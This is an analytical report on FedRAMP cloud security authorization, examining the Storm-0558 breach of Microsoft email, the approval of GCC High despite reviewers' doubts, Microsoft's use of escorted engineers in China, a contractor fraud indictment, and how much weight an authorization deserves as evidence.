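The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23, a week after State's warning. Microsoft initially said the hackers had taken Commerce's data on June 21, but logs later showed they had first got in on June 6. Microsoft turned on the premium log for Commerce but couldn't provide earlier records because it had never collected them. British investigators had the same problem.

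FedRAMP's current fifteen-minute reporting deadline would have done little to speed up the first warning, because Microsoft didn't know about the intrusion until a customer told it.

Some individual victims also took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link, but a new password would not have stopped someone who could forge tokens. About a month later, the FBI told him that hackers had read his personal email.

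### How the key was stolen

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

In September 2023, however, Microsoft had published an apparent explanation. According to that account, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and automatically saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. The dump should have left out the key, but a software error let it in. Employees then moved the dump to a debugging system on the internet-connected corporate network. Microsoft said Storm-0558 had most probably taken the key from there, using an engineer's account it had hacked.

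Many security specialists welcomed the account. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the worlds largest companies* quotes a former National Security Agency employee who called it "top notch". But Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realized this soon after publication and told the Board in November, yet it didn't correct the page until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

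Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were judging their own risk believing that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. An agency that relied on the September account would have thought the problem was solved, even though Microsoft couldn't rule out a second theft in the same way.

Storm-0558 did hack the engineer, who came from Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued corporate credentials to the engineer, and the group captured a login token and reused it to enter the corporate network. The group had access between April and August 2021 and searched documents for information about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

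No direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key. Microsoft said it had no records that could show the theft because of its log retention policies. Microsoft's leading hypothesis in its March 2024 correction was still that an operational mistake had let the key out of the secure signing system and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account. The Board also considered it an open question whether the group had taken other keys.

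### Which authorization covered the mailboxes

The Board did not name the FedRAMP authorization that covered the State and Commerce mailboxes. State's G5 license doesn't identify it, because Microsoft sells that plan for several government environments. One of them, GCC High, was still under FedRAMP review in the summer of 2023, so any federal mailbox there would have been in a cloud without FedRAMP authorization.

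It is also unclear whether the forged tokens would have worked in GCC High or in Microsoft's separate military environment, and the Board did not address the question. The only US government victims it named were the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. Taken literally, the Board's statement that the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account would include the separate environments. But an environment with its own identity system and its own list of trusted keys should have rejected a token signed with a consumer key.

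The breach is therefore not a proven failure of FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5, but it shows what can happen when government email relies on an identity system that also serves the general public.

### What FedRAMP's controls required

Whether a FedRAMP review could have prevented the breach depends on which safeguards it required and which systems its authorization boundary included. The table compares the main failures with FedRAMP's June 2026 control list for Class D (formerly High). That list is newer than the breach, but its controls on key management (SC-12), event logging (AU-2) and penetration testing (CA-8) are much older. The last two columns are inferences, because the boundary and the assessment reports for Exchange Online aren't public.

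| Failure | Closest Class D control | Would an assessor have tested it? | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old consumer key stayed valid | SC-12 | Only against Microsoft's own rules for replacing keys | Doubtful |
| The email service accepted the wrong type of key | CA-8 | Only if a tester thought of trying it | Yes |
| The service accepted tokens that Microsoft hadn't issued | None specific | Probably not | Yes |
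| The key left the secure signing system | SC-12 | Yes, for signing systems inside the boundary | Doubtful |
| A hacked device joined the corporate network | None that reaches a separate corporate network | No | Probably not |
| Customers had to pay for the most useful log | AU-2 | An assessor would check that logs exist, not what they cost | Yes |

Under SC-12, an organization must manage its cryptographic keys according to requirements it sets for itself. An assessor looking at Microsoft's enterprise system would have found automatic key replacement and could reasonably have passed the system. The consumer system wasn't supposed to handle government accounts, so Microsoft would have had a plausible reason to leave it outside the boundary.

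That reason disappeared when the email service began to accept consumer keys, because a theft from the consumer system then threatened government mail. Such a system would be in scope under 20x, but a provider can include it only if it knows about the connection, and Microsoft didn't know about this one.

The flaw in checking keys was the one an assessor had the best chance of finding, because it was in the email service itself. A tester could have asked Microsoft to sign a test token with a consumer key and then tried to open an enterprise mailbox with it. Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 may have found the flaw by trial and error, so finding it may not have required inside knowledge. The flaw reached the email service in 2022, so no assessment completed before then could have found it.

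Most of FedRAMP's identity controls deal with the login. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)* requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and, at Class D, in-person checks of identity evidence. Its guidance requires providers to encrypt login tokens that pass through a browser. Encryption protects a genuine token from someone who intercepts it, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can forge new ones.

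The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly found that existing government requirements did not "consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance".

Other large providers had adopted such practices anyway. After the 2009 hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora, which hit Google and more than 20 other companies, Google rebuilt its identity system. Wherever possible, it now records every credential it issues and checks later requests against that record. AWS avoids reusable tokens in its main access system and has customers sign each request with a narrowly limited key. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. Researchers have linked Storm-0558 to Aurora, so Microsoft was defending against a group with a long record of attacking identity systems.

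These differences mattered a great deal in 2023, but a customer comparing the four companies would not have learned about them from a FedRAMP authorization. A provider could meet the listed controls with any of these designs, including Microsoft's.

### The identity control that FedRAMP left out

NIST added a control for this problem, IA-13, to its SP 800-53 catalogue in November 2023. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe it as a direct response to several prominent attacks on tokens. One was the SolarWinds compromise discovered in 2020, in which hackers also forged login statements and bypassed multi-factor authentication at federal agencies. The government had seen this type of attack more than two years before Storm-0558 used it on Exchange Online.

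The basic control requires organizations to use identity providers and authorization servers to manage identities and access rights. Its three enhancements are more relevant to the breach:

- IA-13(1) requires protection of the keys that sign tokens.
- IA-13(2) requires services to verify a token's source and integrity before granting access.
- IA-13(3) requires organizations to limit how long a token lasts and where it works, and to revoke it when necessary.

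None of FedRAMP's Rev5 classes requires IA-13. FedRAMP publishes all 59 controls and enhancements in the identity family and labels those that belong to Class B, C or D, but IA-13 and its enhancements have no label. The separate Class D list of June 2026 also ends at IA-12.

The most likely reason is that FedRAMP builds its baselines from NIST's, and NIST left IA-13 out of them. CSF Tools' *IA-13*, a reference page, shows the control as not applicable to the low, moderate and high baselines. NIST's omission doesn't fully explain the gap, because FedRAMP adds some controls that NIST's high baseline omits, such as SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration.

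An agency can still require IA-13 for its own system, but FedRAMP limits the extra material agencies can demand from certified providers, which would make compliance harder to check.

Adding IA-13 to the Class D list would help, but the control leaves important choices open. It says that an organization must protect its signing keys, not how long it may use them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft is much more specific:

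| Subject | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|
| Signing keys shared by several cloud customers | Use for no more than 30 days |
| Signing keys for a single cloud customer | Use for no more than three months |
| Key storage for systems rated high | Hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices |
| Keys from a provider's commercial service | Must not work in its FedRAMP-approved service |
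| Access and identity tokens | Generally valid for no more than one hour |

Under the 30-day limit, a key made in 2016 would have gone out of use by early 2017. The rule on commercial keys directly addresses the flaw that let the attackers into enterprise mail, and a test for it would be simple to write and automate. But providers and agencies don't have to follow the guide unless a policy or contract requires it.

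### What became of the Board's recommendations

The Department of Homeland Security published the Board's findings on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email*. In seven of its 25 recommendations, the Board asked CISA, NIST or FedRAMP to change how the government checks cloud providers.

| Recommendation | What the Board wanted | Position in late 2026 |
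|---|---|---|
| 7 | CISA checks each year which identity safeguards the major providers use, and publishes the results | CISA doesn't appear to have published such a review |
| 8 | NIST updates SP 800-53 for cloud identity risks | IA-13 already covered part of this; more detailed guidance came out in draft in December 2025 |
| 21 | FedRAMP sets a threshold for re-evaluating old authorizations, starting with the riskiest | Every Rev5 certification is due to end by December 2028, whatever its risk |
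| 22 | FedRAMP gets a technical advisory group | FedRAMP set one up in 2024 |
| 23 | Government experts carry out special reviews of authorized services in high-impact situations | FedRAMP doesn't appear to have announced one |
| 24 | FedRAMP strengthens logging rules and gives customers the logs free | AU-2 is on the Class D list, but NIST's text for it doesn't entitle customers to free logs |
| 25 | NIST keeps updating its controls and baselines for current threats | NIST issued another catalogue release in August 2025, but IA-13 is still outside its baselines |

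Recommendation 7 would have helped customers most. It would have produced a public comparison of the safeguards that separated Microsoft from its competitors and named any company that refused to answer. Neither a FedRAMP certification nor a provisional authorization provides this information.

Two presidents have since backed some of this work. In a January 2025 cybersecurity order, President Biden told FedRAMP to encourage or require providers to recommend secure settings to agencies (Federal Register (2025)). He also told NIST and CISA to write guidelines on protecting tokens and keys, and told FedRAMP to add those guidelines to its requirements. President Trump narrowed the order in June 2025 but kept these instructions, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*.

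*Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services* explains that Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft is NIST's response to that instruction. The public comment period for the draft closed on January 30, 2026. The control list that FedRAMP issued five months later, three years after the breach, still had no control dedicated to token-signing keys. FedRAMP could add the guidelines in a later edition of its rules, and the executive order gives it a stronger reason to do so than the Board's advice did.

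### Microsoft's reforms and the end of the Board's work

Between June 24 and July 3, 2023, Microsoft revoked the stolen key, corrected how its email service checked tokens, and replaced its other signing keys. It issued the new keys from its enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer. Microsoft later said it had also improved its scanning for stray keys and that its rules now prohibit moving crash dumps out of the production environment. In November 2023, it announced a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative.

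The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. It recommended that the company's leaders consider prioritizing security improvements over new features. It was also troubled by a second intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. In that case a group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence got into corporate email accounts, source code and internal systems.

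Board member Rob Joyce, who had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, was more positive about what Microsoft did afterward. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and strengthen its basic security. In May 2024 the company said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. That September it reported that it had moved the token-signing keys for consumer and enterprise accounts into hardware security modules and that the keys were replaced automatically.

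The last change addresses two of the worst failures, manual key replacement and weak key storage, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Microsoft. A Class D certification wouldn't confirm it, because an assessor could pass a service on all the required controls without applying IA-13 to its signing keys.

The Board did not get the chance to follow up, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Board's. The Board's members had been investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. The Board had relied on voluntary cooperation and could not force Microsoft to change anything, but its repeated questions had led the company to correct its account of the stolen key.

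## Approvals that went ahead despite known doubts

On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data, although its reviewers had written that they lacked confidence in the service's security. For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department clouds, although people involved in the arrangement had warned Microsoft about it. Federal prosecutors allege that a manager at another company ignored repeated warnings that a cloud was missing safeguards and hid the gaps from its assessors.

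### What FedRAMP couldn't find out about GCC High

GCC High is a version of Office 365 that bundles many services, including Exchange Online and the meeting and chat service Teams. Dudley and Burke reconstructed its review from internal documents, meeting minutes and interviews, many with people who spoke only anonymously.

The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. The department allowed only US citizens to work on its computer systems without a waiver, and its specialists thought GCC High could meet its stricter security needs. An independent assessor tested the service, and the department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized it in early 2020. The package reached FedRAMP in April.

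FedRAMP's reviewers soon noticed that the package had no adequate data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. For example, an email containing a witness's address may leave the sender's laptop encrypted, but a Microsoft server might then decrypt it to look for malware before passing it to the server that holds the recipient's mailbox. If the email travels between those servers unencrypted, an intruder on the network between them can read it. A general statement that Microsoft encrypts data in transit would not reveal this gap.

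The reviewers asked for diagrams of every service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption begins and ends. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted. The reviewers never moved on to the other services. They told Dudley and Burke that Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

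John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed the lack of a standard for drawing such diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". His complaint about the standard was fair, although the template should have helped. Two people who had worked on Microsoft's government clouds gave a more worrying explanation, saying that the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products. People familiar with the technology blamed decades-old code for that difficulty. If Microsoft couldn't trace the data's route, it would also have had trouble checking the encryption, although missing diagrams don't prove that encryption was missing. The company says its cloud products meet federal requirements.

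According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the assessor Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, also had doubts, and both privately said in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns in confidence, because the provider pays them and they might not want to criticize it in an official report. FedRAMP learned of the problem this way, but an agency reading only the official assessment would not have.

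FedRAMP later put Kratos under a corrective action plan for not pushing Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with that decision. It stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine. Microsoft said it had always responded to requests. GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, said assessors should report such problems as formal findings.

Dudley and Burke identify the cloud that Storm-0558 broke into as GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. After that breach, in the summer of 2023, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, got a call from the White House, which he understood as support for holding Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else. In October he ended the GCC High review. He wrote that after three years and 18 detailed technical sessions, FedRAMP still couldn't see the service's security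 gaps. Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

### Why FedRAMP approved it anyway

By then GCC High was hard to refuse. The Justice Department had used it since 2020, and other agencies had taken that as a sign that it met federal standards. FedRAMP's public Marketplace also listed it as "in process", which helped Microsoft sell it.

Defense contractors, including Boeing, had also bought GCC High. The Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them before FedRAMP had approved it. As the review dragged on, some contractors worried that they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

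The Justice Department had its own reasons to want an approval. Switching services would have been expensive and difficult, and the department considered the cloud better than the old government data centers. Rogers would also have taken much of the blame if hackers had breached a service that she had authorized but FedRAMP had not. At a December 2023 meeting, she supported Bergin's argument that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department.

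That argument was already weak, because a year earlier the FedRAMP Authorization Act had made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing services. The White House then set out the program's duties in Young's *FedRAMP Policy Memo* (2024). Dudley and Burke quote its requirements that FedRAMP be able to carry out rigorous reviews and consistently validate providers' encryption schemes.

Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the GCC High decisions. It also says she stands by her evaluation and thinks FedRAMP wrongly dismissed the department's work.

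Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It got through only Exchange Online and Teams, but it found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. Like the first team, it concluded that it couldn't be confident in the service's overall security.

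The team noted in its summary that refusing an authorization would affect agencies already using GCC High, and judged an approval with continuing government oversight to be a "better value". This was defensible in 2024 because a refusal wouldn't have removed the agencies' data from the service, and an approval at least let FedRAMP set conditions. But the same reasoning applies to any widely used service, and becomes stronger as more agencies adopt it. The Justice Department's 2020 decision, made before FedRAMP had looked at the package, therefore strongly influenced the result.

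Microsoft executive Lorimer (2026) says in *Built on Trust* that the approval came with a plan to fix the remaining problems under continued oversight. FedRAMP also attached a cover report that listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to read the package carefully and take questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has met the conditions, but budget and staff cuts have left FedRAMP with few people to check.

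An agency that looked only at the Marketplace would have seen a service authorized at High and missed the warning, which was inside the package. The legal presumption that a package is adequate would still apply, though the cover report would give the agency good grounds for asking Microsoft for more.

Lorimer called the reporting flawed and the review exhaustive. He said the authorization meant that the service met the applicable requirements and that long exchanges are normal for such a large cloud, but he didn't address the team's written conclusion. A Microsoft spokesperson told Dudley and Burke that FedRAMP had never sent the company this feedback. When they read it to Bergin, he called it "pretty damning" and said he would be nervous if an assessor had written it. GSA said in its defense that FedRAMP exists to inform agencies' decisions. No official inquiry into the approval appears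 to have followed.

### Engineers in China and their American escorts

In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from news reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to service its clouds, including GCC High. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

The practice had begun with the Defense Department. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used it for nearly a decade on systems holding IL4 and IL5 data, some of which directly supports military operations. An engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on a repair. A "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Teams. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government cloud.

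Under the Defense Department's cloud rules for staff with access to its data, "No Foreign persons may have such access." Microsoft said the foreign engineers had no direct access because only their escorts worked directly on the system. The escorts received training, and a US-based employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. DISA similarly said that escorted experts only advised authorized administrators.

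This defense depends on the escort understanding the commands. In January 2025, the staffing company Insight Global advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The ad required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Insight Global says it checks applicants' technical abilities and trains them. But Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said an escort would have no idea if a script supposedly meant to fix servers did something malicious. He added that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that escorting at least produced a recording and a witness.

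NIST guidance already called for people who repair computers inside restricted offices to be escorted by someone both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts were cleared but often lacked the technical expertise.

Cost was one reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who represented Microsoft in early talks with the government, said defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. He rejected the idea because the extra labor would have made the cloud too expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Another former Microsoft executive said the escort system had helped the company get to market faster, and that audit logs and other safeguards left little risk.

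A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the plan before it began. A project manager at Lockheed Martin, which hired early escorts, doubted that the low pay would attract the right people. A current escort told ProPublica that they had repeatedly raised the skills gap with Microsoft, most recently in April 2025.

In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor, Tom Schiller, took the complaint to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three others under oath, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA management. When ProPublica asked about escorts in 2025, a DISA spokesperson at first couldn't find anyone who knew about them.

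### What Microsoft told the Defense Department

Microsoft says it disclosed escorting in the documents it submitted for approval. In August 2025, ProPublica published details of one of those documents, a 125-page security plan for Azure Government dated February 28, 2025. DISA had issued a new edition of its security guide for cloud providers a month before the plan's date.

About two-thirds of the way through the plan, Microsoft said that when "non-screened personnel" needed access, a screened operator would escort them. The plan didn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that the operator could be a contractor from a staffing company. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

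The wording was incomplete, but it gave a DISA reviewer who knew the rules on background investigations enough to ask who the unscreened people were and where they worked. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". He also said Microsoft should admit that the practice was wrong.

Kratos, which also assessed this cloud, had seen demonstrations of the escort process, but Microsoft hadn't given any directly to federal officials. Kratos said its work determines whether a provider has documented its controls accurately. It didn't say whether Microsoft's plan met that standard, or whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign.

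### How the rules changed

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department clouds in July 2025. According to another ProPublica investigation, it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, whose users included the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Microsoft later ended the practice on other government systems.

In late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth acknowledged that Microsoft had designed its program to comply with contracting rules, but said the program had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. He ordered an outside audit of the program and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code.

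The new requirements came in stages:

| Date | Source of the requirement | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DISA's security guide | Foreign workers must come from "non-adversarial countries"; escorts must understand the technology; logs must identify both people, the foreign worker's country and the commands they ran |
| December 2025 | Annual defense law | People from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not have direct or indirect access |
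| June 2026 | DISA's security guide | Anyone who can log in, run commands or see protected information must meet the staff rules, even with an escort |

The September changes, which ProPublica reported, addressed the weakest part of the system by requiring qualified escorts, but they also explicitly allowed some escorted foreign workers. In July, Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. His department later said that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country.

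President Trump signed the defense law on December 18, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The ban is in Section 1692. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as applying to citizens of countries of concern, so a Chinese engineer would still be barred after moving to an office in another country. "Indirect" access presumably covers dictating commands to an escort. The law doesn't name India or any European Union country, where Microsoft also has engineers.

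The law also required the defense secretary to brief Congress on the changes by June 1, 2026, and then once a year for three years. The Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the investigation and the audit were going. No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer attacked a government system, but many escorts couldn't have recognized a well-disguised attack.

### The false-statement prosecution

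In the third case, prosecutors allege that an insider deliberately deceived the reviewers. On December 9, 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor in Virginia. The law firm Hogan Lovells says news outlets widely identified the contractor as Accenture Federal Services. Its customers included the Army, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the State Department, according to WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026).

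Prosecutors allege that from March 2020 to November 2021, Hillmer, a senior manager at a government contractor, falsely claimed that the company's cloud platform had the safeguards required for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme*, 2025). According to the indictment, Hillmer did so despite repeated warnings that the platform lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring.

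Prosecutors also allege that Hillmer hid these problems from independent assessors in 2020 and 2021, told colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations, and misled the Army into sponsoring the platform for a provisional authorization. Hogan Lovells values the government contracts at more than $250 million.

Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Each wire fraud count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Dudley and Burke reported in March 2026 that Hillmer had pleaded not guilty. Hillmer is presumed innocent, and there appears to have been no verdict or other outcome by December 2026.

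If the allegations are true, the provider's staff showed the assessors demonstrations staged to mislead them. FedRAMP's current rule against relying on documents or screenshots alone would make missing logs harder to hide, as long as the assessor chose which machines to inspect and the staff couldn't prepare those machines first.

The threat of prison may also discourage false claims. Hogan Lovells argues that the charges show individuals can be personally liable, even though a case against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds had been dismissed the month before. But fraud law applies only to people who knowingly mislead the government, and there is no public sign that prosecutors have brought a fraud case against Microsoft or anyone involved in approving GCC High.

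### How far the cases generalize

In all three cases, the approving officials relied heavily on what the provider told them, while people closer to the system knew or suspected more. The assessors of GCC High shared their concerns privately, and Schiller's complaint about escorts reached DISA's management. In the Hillmer case, the platform went through its audits despite the alleged warnings.

Better information might have changed the decisions on escorts and on the Virginia contractor's platform. It would have made less difference to the decision on GCC High, because FedRAMP's reviewers had already written down their doubts. Refusing GCC High would have been much easier before agencies and contractors depended on it.

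These three cases were chosen because they went wrong, so dividing three by the roughly 660 services that held FedRAMP's approval in July 2026 would not give a meaningful failure rate. Two of the three involve Microsoft, whose older software and large global workforce make it unlike many other providers. One of the three is still only an allegation.

The true rate could be lower or higher than these cases suggest. Journalists publicized the first two, and escorting had continued for years despite routine reviews by FedRAMP and DISA, so similar problems may exist elsewhere. To estimate how common they are, the government would have to choose approved services at random and pay testers with no ties to the providers to reassess them.

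## How much an authorization should count as evidence

The law requires federal agencies to accept a FedRAMP certification as an adequate basis for their own decisions. How much the certification shows about a service's security depends on the type of flaw. It can make a known, unpatched bug much less likely while leaving a hidden design flaw almost as likely as before. No published study appears to have isolated FedRAMP's effect on breaches.

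### The presumption of adequacy

Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, an agency must presume that the security assessment and other material in a certified service's package are adequate for its own authorization to operate (ATO). An official can therefore rely on the existing tests without repeating them, but doesn't have to believe that the service is secure. The section of the U.S. Code containing this presumption, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, leaves each agency responsible for following federal information security law in every cloud service it uses.

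The presumption binds only the executive branch. The legal definition of "agency", which FedRAMP quotes on its website, covers executive and military departments, government corporations and other executive bodies. States, private companies and insurers can decide for themselves how much weight to give a certification.

According to the text that FedRAMP reproduces, Memorandum M-24-15 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also limits the presumption to agency systems rated at or below the level of the service's authorization. The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up the required monitoring. The memo adds that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service".

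An agency can depart from the presumption in two ways. The agency's head can find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package, for example because a law applies to the agency's use of the system. Or the agency can find the package "wholly or substantially deficient", in which case it must tell FedRAMP and record its reasons in any new package. FedRAMP's director then decides whether to use the program's resources for further work. An official can accept the package as adequate and still decide that the service is too risky for the agency.

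FedRAMP's June 2026 rules restrict agencies' requests for extra material but let them ask for clarification. The rules also stop agencies from insisting on one review method over the other without a demonstrable need. An agency that trusts automated 20x evidence more than a Rev5 package can't require 20x on that basis alone, and the same limit applies to an agency that prefers Rev5. FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model*, a preview text from May, was more permissive, calling extra contract terms "expected and acceptable" and giving the example of monthly reports instead of quarterly ones. Because the two texts are somewhat hard to reconcile, an agency that wants such a term would be wise to record why it needs it and notify FedRAMP.

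Congress gave the Act a five-year life. Unless it renews the law, the statutory presumption will end on December 23, 2027.

### What a class describes

A FedRAMP class shows how much assurance a provider has agreed to supply, and FedRAMP states that classes "are not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is". Assurance here means the information agencies receive about the service, how detailed it is, and how often they receive it. Providers in Classes C and D typically give agencies details they would never share with private customers. FedRAMP says many services with "world-class security programs" seek only Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

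A Class B service could have better defenses than a Class D service. But FedRAMP lets agencies use the class as a quick gauge of a provider's general investment in security. A higher class is a good reason to expect better records and a weaker reason to expect better protection.

FedRAMP presumes a Class D package adequate for "most" agency systems at any impact level, especially when the agency adds safeguards of its own.

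In 2024, OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, the original text of M-24-15, called for an expert program that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers. But FedRAMP now leaves agencies to decide whether a service is secure enough, and its strongest penalty for a provider that refuses to correct a problem is to revoke the certification. Eric Mill, who co-wrote the memo, told ProPublica that when there is a security issue, the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher".

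### Authorization as a test result

An approval can be weighed like the result of a medical test. It is evidence against a flaw only to the extent that services with the flaw are less likely to pass than services without it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

chance of the flaw after approval = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance of the flaw before the review, a is the chance that a service with the flaw passes, and b is the chance that a service without it passes.

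The two examples below are illustrative, with invented numbers. Each imagines 1,000 services, half of which have the flaw, so p is 50%.

| Illustrative flaw | Passes with the flaw (a) | Passes without it (b) | Services approved | Approved services with the flaw | Chance of the flaw after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw that nobody has patched | 0.2 | 0.95 | 575 | 100 | About 17% |
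| A hidden design flaw in key handling | 0.9 | 0.98 | 940 | 450 | About 48% |

Scanning software recognizes most known flaws, so a service with an unpatched one will probably fail until the provider fixes it. An approval therefore cuts the chance of such a flaw from 50% to about 17%. A design flaw in key handling is harder to detect because every documented safeguard may work as described. For example, Microsoft's email service accepted tokens signed with the wrong type of key, which an assessor would have discovered only by thinking to try such a token. If 90% of services with a design flaw pass, an approval barely changes the odds that a service has one.

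A failure would be much more informative than a pass. In the second example, 60 services fail and 50 of them have the flaw, so a service that fails has about an 83% chance of having it. Written doubts from reviewers deserve similar attention. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High cloud despite such doubts, and an agency considering it would have learned more from the warning in the package than from the High label.

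The number of agencies using a service adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten agencies each ran an independent test like the one in the second example and all approved the service, the chance of the hidden flaw would fall to about 30%, but it would stay at 48% if they all relied on the same package.

### What sets the numbers

If FedRAMP's rules don't cover a weakness, a service that has it is about as likely to pass as one that doesn't. For example, FedRAMP's baselines omit IA-13, the control that deals with token-signing keys. Such gaps are common in security standards. *Compliance Cautions* (2020) found 148 problems that could remain even if an organization complied perfectly with three US standards. Experts who assessed 49 of them confirmed that 36 existed in their own organizations.

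The depth of testing matters just as much. Since June 2026, assessors have had to check hundreds of FedRAMP's own rules in addition to the controls. FedRAMP expects most of these checks to be quick, but they could leave assessors less time to attempt the difficult attacks that reveal design flaws.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how easily a flawed website could pass payment card security certification, a different kind of review from a cloud authorization. They built a test shopping website, planted 35 types of vulnerability in it and ordered scans from six companies that certify online merchants. All six issued certificates while major vulnerabilities remained. Some scanners detected a problem that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet, and certified the site anyway. The researchers then checked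 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

These were remote scans that cost between $250 and $2,995 a year. FedRAMP assessors inspect systems and interview engineers, so they should catch far more. The method is still useful because it estimates the chance that a flawed service passes, which is the figure that matters most in the two examples. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on FedRAMP assessors.

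An authorization also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Suppose the service in the first example passed a year ago, when that left a 17% chance of an unpatched flaw. If a service without such a flaw has a 20% chance of developing one within a year, and nobody fixes anything, the chance is now about 34%. Some Rev5 controls can go three years between independent tests.

In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues studied products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products such as smart cards. They found that 59% of the known vulnerabilities in these products became public after certification. Evaluators couldn't have looked those up beforehand, though skilled ones might have found some themselves. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public before certification.

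The assessor's incentives also affect the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, as cloud providers do. Auditors had to have qualified staff and be recertified every two years, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

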